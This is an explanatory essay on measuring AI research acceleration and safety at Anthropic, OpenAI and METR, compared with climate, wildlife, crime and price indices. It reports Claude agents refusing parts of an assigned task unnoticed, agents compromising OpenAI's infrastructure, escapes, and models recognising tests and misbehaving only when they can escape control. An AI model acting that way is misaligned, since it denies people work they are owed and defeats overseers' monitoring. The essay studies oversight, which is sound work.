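The monitor also can't stop an agent from leaving work undone. According to an article carried by Webull, Anthropic disclosed a case in which Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task and no one noticed until a manual review three days later. The monitor could have allowed every action the agents did take.

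### Computing power for safety

Anthropic used about 6% of its R&D computing power for safety work, such as alignment research and evaluations, in the week from 13 to 20 July. For R&D done by AI, the share was about 12%. The company calls both figures conservative because, when computing served safety and capability equally, it counted that computing as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*.

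A higher share would ideally mean more safety research, but the share also changes when a company's other computing does. Suppose a company uses 6 units of computing for safety and 94 for everything else, then halves the 94 because a large training run has finished. The safety share rises from 6% to 11%, although the company does no more safety work than before. A large new run can also lower the share without taking anything away from safety researchers.

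Anthropic also points out that safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model. A team that spends months thinking about how to detect deception may use almost none. Measuring staff time and spending would capture more of this work.

One week is a short sample, and a company's use of computing can change quickly, as OpenAI's did that same summer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes restrictions the company imposed on its reinforcement learning after agents compromised its research infrastructure. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for reinforcement learning experiments with its new Astra models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI's safety share for that period would be unusually high if it counted these runs as safety work, but might hardly change if it counted them as ordinary training.

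On 7 August OpenAI added restrictions specific to Astra. In the following week the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but other models' allocation rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Measuring only Astra would have shown a sharp slowdown, even though most of the computing it lost had moved to other models.

### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked.

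Those hours measure effort rather than results, and the agents still needed a lot of help. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a human four to eight hours. Kahn (2026) covered the figures for Fortune in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of task difficulty, which OpenAI estimated from how long a task would take a person. In January researchers used agents mainly to write code, but by August they also used them much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs.

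A change in the mix of tasks can raise the average success rate even when the agents don't improve. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 30% of coding tasks. The average is 55% if researchers give them equal numbers of each, and 65% if 70% of the tasks are monitoring. The average can also fall without the agents getting worse, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

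Missing outcomes also make the success rate uncertain. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 40 are unclear. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. OpenAI could publish the number of unclear cases beside the success rate.

Readers can't tell from Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's success rates which company has automated more, because Anthropic's figure is a share of all its AI R&D, while OpenAI's figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. A company could have a 90% success rate and delegate very little. Anthropic has adopted Epoch AI's automation scale, and OpenAI has adopted Epoch AI's list of research activities. Epoch AI argues that a shared list would make companies' figures easier to compare, though someone would still have to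 measure how AI performs on each task.

### METR's estimate of acceleration

How fast a company's models are improving matters more for risk than how much work its agents do. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how fast Anthropic's models were improving and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the estimate. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. It refused a few requests that it considered too sensitive. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

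Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of improvement compared with earlier |
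|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumption about how difficult the test tasks are. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR thought most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what the benchmarks can establish.

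The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. For example, if a company gains 10 points in a slow year and 20 the next, its rate of progress doubles. Including an earlier year with a gain of 16 raises the average before the acceleration to 13, so the rate increases by only about half. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump.

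METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before, then on a simple reading of that guess it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI. The 80% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

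In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and pointed to its own research on how poorly people estimate such gains.

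METR's estimate could be right even if the answers were accurate. If half the work of making a better model went 12 times as fast, and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before, the whole process would be about 1.8 times as fast. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. They can now try many more ideas, but an experiment that is quick to set up may still take weeks to run or produce nothing useful.

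### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. Brinsa reports that the public version of the August risk report described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

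The public statement was consistent with that number, but readers could reasonably have imagined a weaker acceleration, such as 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's findings, Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed it, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

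### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted material.

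Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR (reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought the company had made the right decision.

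The safety reason is plausible, because if a training method caused much of the speed-up, publishing it could help every competitor. But the two reasons usually lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how the findings looked, because it was about to sell shares to the public.

The missing evidence matters most for the forecast. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more information. An outside expert on chips or training data might spot a mistake in that analysis if they could read it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. A second group of experts could instead read it confidentially, which would provide some of the same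 scrutiny without helping competitors.

### Who will check the figures

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. Taking no payment protects METR from one source of pressure, but it still depends on companies for access, and Anthropic could decline to invite it back.

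Anthropic plans a more permanent arrangement, in which evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that they will have access comparable to employees'. They are supposed to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the three Anthropic published in September. If several organisations are involved, one can notice what another has missed, and the company would find it harder to replace a critic quietly.

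OpenAI argues that it and other AI companies should be required to publish their progress towards AI that can improve itself. In September it promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and disclosed six cases, according to The Indian Express.

If every company had to publish figures, someone would still have to check them. A company could truthfully report that a monitor examines every action without knowing how much misconduct the monitor misses. Evaluators inside the company could find out by staging harmful actions.

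### What readers need from a company's series

Readers can trust a company's figures more if it fixes the definitions in advance. Anthropic would have to state how it divides up research tasks, which model grades them and what counts as safety computing. Dates need a definition too, because a series based on public releases would make progress look slower if companies began to keep their models private for longer. METR dated unreleased models on its timeline by the day most employees could use them.

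A company should also publish figures for every period, not just selected ones. Readers can't rule out from a single week that Anthropic chose its week in July because the result looked good, although nothing suggests that it did. Companies can record the use of their chips automatically, so reporting every week of the year should take little more work than reporting one. The full series would also show whether the safety share rises after an incident and falls back once public attention moves on.

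Finally, outside evaluators need *the right to publish bad news*. Suppose four of ten reviews are unfavourable and companies block three of those four. The public sees seven reviews, only one of them unfavourable, and concludes that problems are much rarer than they are, even if every published review is accurate. METR's right to disclose redactions reduces this problem, but an evaluator may be unable to disclose that a company vetoed its entire review. Companies could agree to a publication date before the work begins, so that outsiders would at least know when a review was missing.

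## How climate, wildlife, crime and prices are measured, compared with AI

Researchers in other fields have spent decades on measurement problems that are new in AI. Climate scientists add up emissions of gases that do different amounts of damage, and ecologists summarise thousands of wildlife trends in one figure. Criminologists count events that victims often don't report, and price statisticians track the cost of living while the products on sale keep changing. Their solutions are imperfect, but people measuring AI could borrow several of them.

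### Climate: adding up different gases

Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide does, tonne for tonne, but it stays in the air for only about 12 years, while carbon dioxide lasts far longer. To set one target for both, governments convert each gas into *carbon dioxide equivalents*. They multiply the tonnes emitted by the gas's *global warming potential*:

$$\text{GWP}(H) = \frac{\int_0^H F_{\text{gas}}(t)\,dt}{\int_0^H F_{\text{CO}_2}(t)\,dt}$$

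Here $F(t)$ is the extra heat that a tonne of the gas traps $t$ years after its release, and $H$ is the number of years over which scientists add it up. Over 100 years, methane counts about 28 times as much as carbon dioxide, according to The Indian Express' *Are we measuring global warming wrong*. Over about 20 years, it counts roughly 80 times as much, the short-term figure in Greenpeace's *NZ’s controversial methane targets could spark global race to the bottom* (2026).

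Suppose a government can afford either to repair gas pipelines that leak 1,000 tonnes of methane a year or to close a small power station that emits 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Measured over 100 years, the leaks are equivalent to 28,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so closing the power station does more good. Repairing the pipelines does more good if the effect is measured over 20 years, because the leaks are then equivalent to 80,000 tonnes.

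Physics can't determine which horizon is right. UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023), a report by the secretariat of the United Nations climate convention, describes how governments came to use 100 years. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, offered 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion and attached no special significance to any. Governments chose 100 years for the Kyoto Protocol a few years later.

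Economists have since matched these time horizons to *discount rates*, which set how much less a given amount of damage counts for each year of delay. The 100-year horizon fits a rate of 3–5%, and the 20-year horizon fits a rate above 10%. At 4%, damage 50 years from now counts 14% as much as the same damage today, and at 10% it counts less than 1% as much. The IPCC's slides for the workshop refer to "implicit value judgements in metrics".

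A somewhat arbitrary unit can still be good enough. The IPCC found that plans based on the 100-year horizon cost only a few per cent more than the cheapest way of limiting warming to 2°C. One reason is that much methane is cheap enough to be worth preventing under any plausible weight, while some, especially from farming, is too expensive under all of them. The same may be true of AI. If a cheap safeguard prevents both fraud and deaths, people can adopt it without deciding how many frauds are as bad as one death.

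The choice of baseline has caused a more bitter argument than the choice of time horizon. When methane emissions are steady, new methane roughly replaces what breaks down, so the temperature hardly rises further. An alternative metric called GWP* accounts for this by tracking changes in the emission rate. If a country's methane emissions fall by about 0.3% a year, they cause no *additional* warming compared with today, but they still cause a lot of *marginal* warming, which is the difference between the actual temperature and what it would be without them. Methane has already warmed the planet by about 0.5°C.

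New Zealand has adopted a target of "no additional warming". Greenpeace, which opposes the change, says it weakened the country's methane target by almost half. *Why are scientists worried about the new global methane rules* (Das, 2026) reports that 42 climate scientists object to such targets because they reward countries that polluted heavily in the past. The scientists accept the science behind the GWP* metric but oppose using it to justify these targets. Researchers estimate that a similar approach in Ireland could permit an extra 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2031 and 2035.

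The usual metric also has faults. Agriland quotes the IPCC's finding that, over 20 years, it overstates the effect of constant methane emissions by a factor of three to four and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of four to five. But the scientists' objection is sound, because a metric can predict temperature well and be a poor way to divide responsibility. Öko-Institut's *Metrics for methane emissions* notes that a country can have a negative GWP* figure while still emitting a great deal.

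An AI target could have the same flaw. Suppose an established company's chatbot contributes to 1,000 injuries a year and a new competitor's chatbot contributes to 50. A rule of "no additional harm" would let the first company continue as before but put the second in breach. The choice of baseline matters for habitat offsets too.

Climate scientists address these problems in two ways. They report each gas separately beside the total, so that readers can apply a different time horizon. They also reconsider the target whenever the metric changes, because keeping the same number under a new metric can produce a different climate. Designers of an AI index could do both.

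AI has no equivalent of the physics that underlies global warming potentials. The workshop's experts put the uncertainty in those potentials at around 40%, whereas two reasonable analysts could differ by a factor of 500 over how close July's AI escapes came to catastrophe. Putting the AI estimates in a common unit would make them easier to add up, but no more accurate.

### Wildlife: a few populations and a global average

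The *Living Planet Index* is probably the best-known measure of the state of wildlife. According to Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026), the latest edition covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. It shows an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022, although about half the populations are stable or growing.

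The index starts at 1 in 1970. Each year its makers calculate how much every population has grown or shrunk, take the geometric mean of those changes, and multiply the previous year's index by the result. Without the weights for species and regions, the formula is:

$$I_t = I_{t-1} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{N_{i,t}}{N_{i,t-1}}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $N_{i,t}$ is the size of population $i$ in year $t$, and $n$ is the number of populations. The result can differ greatly from the change in the number of animals, as Puurtinen, Elo and Kotiaho (2022), in *The Living Planet Index does not measure abundance*, show with pairs of imaginary populations:

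| Population A | Population B | Change in total animals | Change in index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 → 200 | 100 → 50 | +25% | 0% |
| 100 → 150 | 100 → 50 | 0% | −13% |
| 100 → 190 | 100 → 10 | 0% | −56% |

The more the trends differ from one another, the further the index falls below the change in the total. This isn't necessarily a mistake. If one species doubled while an equally numerous one died out, the total would stay the same, but few conservationists would call that stable. However, people misread "73%" as the share of animals that have disappeared.

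In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (*Nature*, 2020), Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues examined how many populations were responsible for the decline. The index showed a loss of more than 50% across the 14,700 populations they used. Removing the 354 that had declined fastest, or 2.4%, turned the loss into a slight gain. Removing the same share of the fastest-growing populations instead deepened the decline to 71%.

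They then used a statistical model to separate extreme trends from typical ones in 57 groups, such as the freshwater birds of one region. About 1% of populations were in clusters of extreme decline and 0.4% in clusters of extreme growth. Taken together, the other 98.6% had no overall trend, although three groups in the Indo-Pacific were clearly in widespread decline and seven others probably were.

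Murali, Caetano and colleagues (2022) replied in the same journal with *Emphasizing declining populations in the Living Planet Report*, objecting to the removal of populations from only one end of the range. Using newer data, they removed equal numbers from both ends, 3.1% of the total, and the decline barely changed, from 67% to 65%. They also found that researchers monitor wildlife disproportionately inside protected areas, so the true trend may be worse.

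Leung and colleagues responded with a simulation in which 5% of populations crashed, 2.5% soared and the rest were stable on average. Removing extremes from both ends of the simulated data also made little difference at first, because more crashes than booms remained, so Murali and colleagues' test can't show that decline is typical. But Murali and colleagues were right that the crashes are real information, which a conservation agency can't discard as outliers.

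In *Do not downplay biodiversity loss* (2022), Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues argued that methods based on yearly changes can miss slow trends. The world has clearly warmed since 1880, but the average yearly change in temperature is so small compared with ordinary fluctuations that a simple test can't distinguish it from zero. Leung and colleagues replied that this problem is much worse for a single series than for 14,700 series together, which could reveal a uniform decline of just 0.2% a year. Their reply answers the statistical point but not the whole objection, because they called a decline strong only above about 1.5% a year. By that standard, North America's loss of 29% of its birds in 48 years wouldn't count as strong, since it averaged less than 0.8% a year.

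Sparse early data can also distort later values, because each year's index is calculated from the previous year's. *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) found that a single population of vipers had represented all reptiles and amphibians in Europe and northern Asia from 1974 to 1977. Removing that population's four records changed the region's final index value from 0.83, a fall of 17%, to 1.72, a rise of 72%. The index's makers have since dropped the population from the global calculation, but other groups still depend on a single population.

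The choice of weights can also change an index. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) reports a decline of 58% when regions and groups are weighted by their number of species, and 20% when they aren't. The weights are reasonable because scientists study European birds far more than tropical frogs, but they make the index depend heavily on the places with the least data.

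An AI index that starts in 2023, when few series existed, could have the same kind of error. The test that Leung and colleagues used takes little work, and Trout and colleagues did something similar when they recalculated their incident index leaving out one series at a time. Anyone who averages many AI hazards should also publish how many are getting worse, how many are improving, and which are changing fastest. If 98 out of 100 hazards are stable and two are growing tenfold a year, knowing which two are growing is more useful than knowing the average.

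### Crime: asking the victims

Police can record only the crimes they hear about, and victims in the United States typically report fewer than half of violent crimes. Recorded crime can therefore rise because people trust the police more or because officers keep better records. In 2014 Britain's statistics regulator withdrew its quality mark from the police figures for England and Wales, partly because of evidence that forces were failing to record crimes. Recorded violence then rose steeply as forces improved their recording, while the national crime survey showed no comparable increase.

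A *victim survey* measures crime without relying on police records. Interviewers ask a random sample of the population what crimes they have suffered in the past year and whether they reported them. Because the questions and sampling method stay much the same, a change in the answers is better evidence of a change in crime than a change in police records.

A survey of AI harm could do the same for incident databases. Interviewers could ask each person how often they use AI, whether it has harmed them, and whether they told anyone. The answers would provide estimates of exposure, harm per use and the share of cases reported, using one set of definitions for every company's products. Researchers now have to take most exposure figures from the companies.

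Several organisations already ask large samples of Americans about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February about their use of AI and the effects they expect. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) tracks use, attitudes and trust over several rounds, and Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) compared answers from spring and summer. These surveys mainly cover use and opinion. Some victim surveys have covered particular harms. In one, published in 2024, 2.2% of over 16,000 people in ten countries said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. But no statistics office appears to run a regular survey of AI harm in general.

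Such a survey would work best for fairly common harms. If a harm affects 2% of adults a year, a sample the size of Pew's would include about 100 victims, give or take 20, which is enough to detect a doubling. If it affects one adult in 1,000, the sample would include about five, and chance could easily produce two victims one year and eight the next. National crime surveys interview tens of thousands of people partly for this reason.

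Victims can also report only what they know happened to them. People notice when someone steals their bicycle, but a job applicant rarely learns that software lowered their score, and a pensioner may not realise that a caller's voice was artificial. Interviewers could catch more cases like the pensioner's by asking first about the event ("Did a caller pretend to be a relative?") and then about AI. Surveys of victims can't count deaths, so statisticians take homicide figures from other records. Coroners' findings would be a natural source for deaths linked to chatbots.

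Surveys still don't show how to compare the harm of a theft with that of a murder. The *Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, created by Lawrence Sherman, Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud, scores each offence in days of prison. It uses the starting point in the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, before a judge considers the offender's record. According to the University of Cambridge, homicide starts at 15 years, or 5,475 days. If a minor theft counts as one day, one homicide outweighs 5,000 thefts. The index's creators compare it to a cost-of-living index, according to a university announcement.

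The choice of legal weights still matters. Britain's Office for National Statistics has a rival score based on the sentences that courts actually impose. When Ashby used both scores to find the most important types of crime and the worst-affected areas, the results differed substantially. The weights also change over time. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the crime harm index?* describes revisions to reflect new sentencing guidelines and the new offence of non-fatal strangulation. If the starting-point sentence for an offence rises from four years to five, its measured harm increases by 25% with no extra crime, unless statisticians also recalculate the earlier years.

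The main advantage of legal weights for AI harms is that other people chose them, in public and for another purpose. With invented weights, Larch's total harm could rise by 31% or fall by 31% depending on the weights chosen, and its makers would prefer those that showed a fall. Sentencing guidelines already cover fraud and sexual images, whether or not the offender used AI. They don't cover a chatbot's bad medical advice, for which compensation awards might be a better guide. Legal weights wouldn't settle which harms are worst, but they would make it harder for a company to pick weights that favor its own product.

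### Prices: comparing products that keep changing

A consumer price index measures what it costs to buy the same basket of goods at two different times:

$$P = \frac{\sum p_1 q_0}{\sum p_0 q_0}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the earlier and later prices, and $q_0$ is how much of each product households bought in the earlier period. This fixed basket works for products like bread, but not for phones and computers, because shops stop selling old models. Statisticians therefore divide the series into short periods, measure the price change over each with a current basket, and multiply the results together. They call this *chaining*.

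Suppose a phone costs €400 in January and €420 in June, when a better model sells for €630. By December the old phone is no longer sold and the new one costs €600. The price index follows the old phone from 100 in January to 105 in June, then follows the new phone's fall from €630 to €600, which brings the index back to 100 (105 × 600/630). The €210 gap between the two phones in June doesn't count as inflation, because the statistician assumes it reflects the new phone's higher quality.

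If the two products are never on sale together, someone has to estimate the value of the improvement. Suppose a laptop costs €900 and its replacement costs €1,000 but has extra memory, which buyers of other laptops pay €150 for. Subtracting that €150 gives a comparable price of €850, so the measured price has fallen by 5.6% even though the customer pays more. These adjustments have large consequences because pensions and tax thresholds often depend on the price index. In 1996 a commission appointed by the US Senate estimated that American inflation figures were about 1.1 percentage points too high each year, and attributed more than half of the error to new products and better quality.

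Replacing a saturated AI benchmark is a similar problem. Epoch AI links old and new tests through models that took both, much as the price statistician links the two phones in June. AI researchers have an advantage over price statisticians, who cannot buy a new 1990 computer today, because they can give a 2026 test to a 2023 model if someone has kept a working copy. Companies withdraw old models, so whoever maintains an index should secure access to a fixed set of them.

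An overlap between an old and a new test can't correct for a change in what is measured. When METR introduced new tasks, it could have joined the old and new series at one model so that the level didn't jump. But the new tasks also implied faster progress, and joining the series wouldn't show which rate was right. Price statisticians weight products by household spending. Weighting AI tests by what people ask AI to do would give almost no weight to the most dangerous abilities, because hardly anyone uses them.

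Chaining can also introduce errors. Suppose two products each cost €1. In the first month one doubles to €2 and the other halves to €0.50, so the average of the two ratios is 1.25. In the second month both return to €1, and the average is again 1.25. The chained index is 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56, which means 56% inflation although both prices are back where they started. The geometric mean avoids this, since √(2 × 0.5) = 1. Britain's Retail Prices Index lost its official status as a national statistic in 2013, partly because it used arithmetic averages of price ratios. Makers of an AI index who relink it every few months should regularly compare distant years directly, because the index could drift for similar reasons.

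Safety scores also need an equivalent of quality adjustment. Suppose a model fulfils 4% of dangerous requests, and criminals succeed with 10% of its answers. Its successor fulfils only 2%, but its answers are better, and criminals succeed with 40% of them. The refusal score has improved, yet the share of dangerous requests that lead to a successful crime has doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%. Statisticians can estimate the value of extra memory from shoppers' choices, but researchers need uplift studies to learn how much damage a better answer can do.

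Price indices also show why measurement needs to be independent of those who benefit from the result. In 2007 Argentina's government intervened in its statistics office, and for years afterwards the official inflation rate was far below independent estimates. A well-known and respected method did not protect the figures once the government could interfere with them.

### Which of AI's difficulties are unusual

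| | Climate | Wildlife | Crime | Prices | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Proportional change in populations | Days in prison | Money | None that covers most harms |
| Agreed baseline | Pre-industrial temperature, though countries dispute how to judge methane | 1970 | Earlier years of the same survey | A base year | None |
| Known exposure | Good records of fuel and livestock | Poor in the tropics | Good population figures | Good surveys of spending | Mostly companies' own figures |
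| Frequency of the events that matter | Constant emissions | Yearly changes, with rare extinctions | Frequent, except the worst crimes | Constant | Frequent small harms, no catastrophe so far |
| Ease of attribution | Good for emissions, harder for a single storm | Often several causes at once | Usually clear that a crime occurred | The index needs none | Often disputed or unnoticed |
| Reaction to measurement | Governments choose convenient metrics | Animals don't react | Police can fail to record crimes | Governments can interfere | Companies can train for tests, and models can recognise them |

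Much of the last column describes ordinary measurement problems. Linked tests can replace saturated ones, victim surveys can correct for unreported harm, and published weights can combine harms of different severity. Measuring exposure requires a disclosure rule rather than a new discovery. Crash rates for driverless cars, for example, could be calculated once a company disclosed its mileage. A baseline only has to be chosen and kept fixed. The choice of 1970 for wildlife has no deep justification, but keeping it fixed lets everyone see the change since then.

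Researchers can estimate harm across a group even when it is hard to attribute individual cases. Epidemiologists can't tell which smokers with lung cancer would have avoided it if they hadn't smoked, but they can estimate how many by comparing smokers with non-smokers. Researchers could estimate the harm from biased hiring software in a similar way, by submitting matched applications that differ only in the applicant's age. Applicants wouldn't need to know they had been harmed, but the researchers would need access to the software.

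Catastrophes are a more serious exception, because measures of climate, wildlife, crime and prices don't have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Nuclear regulators make such estimates from precursors, which are smaller failures that could have led to a serious accident, but AI still lacks the failure records this method needs.

The other exception is that an AI model can behave differently because someone is measuring it. The nearest precedent is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and European regulators later made road tests compulsory.

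Monitoring models in ordinary use is like testing a car's emissions on the road, and it should catch a model that cheats customers every day but behaves well in evaluations. It is less useful for detecting the behaviour that worries researchers most, because a diesel car pollutes on every journey, whereas a model might misbehave only when it has a real chance to escape control. Ordinary use may never offer that chance, so testers have to stage it, and a capable model may detect that the situation is staged.
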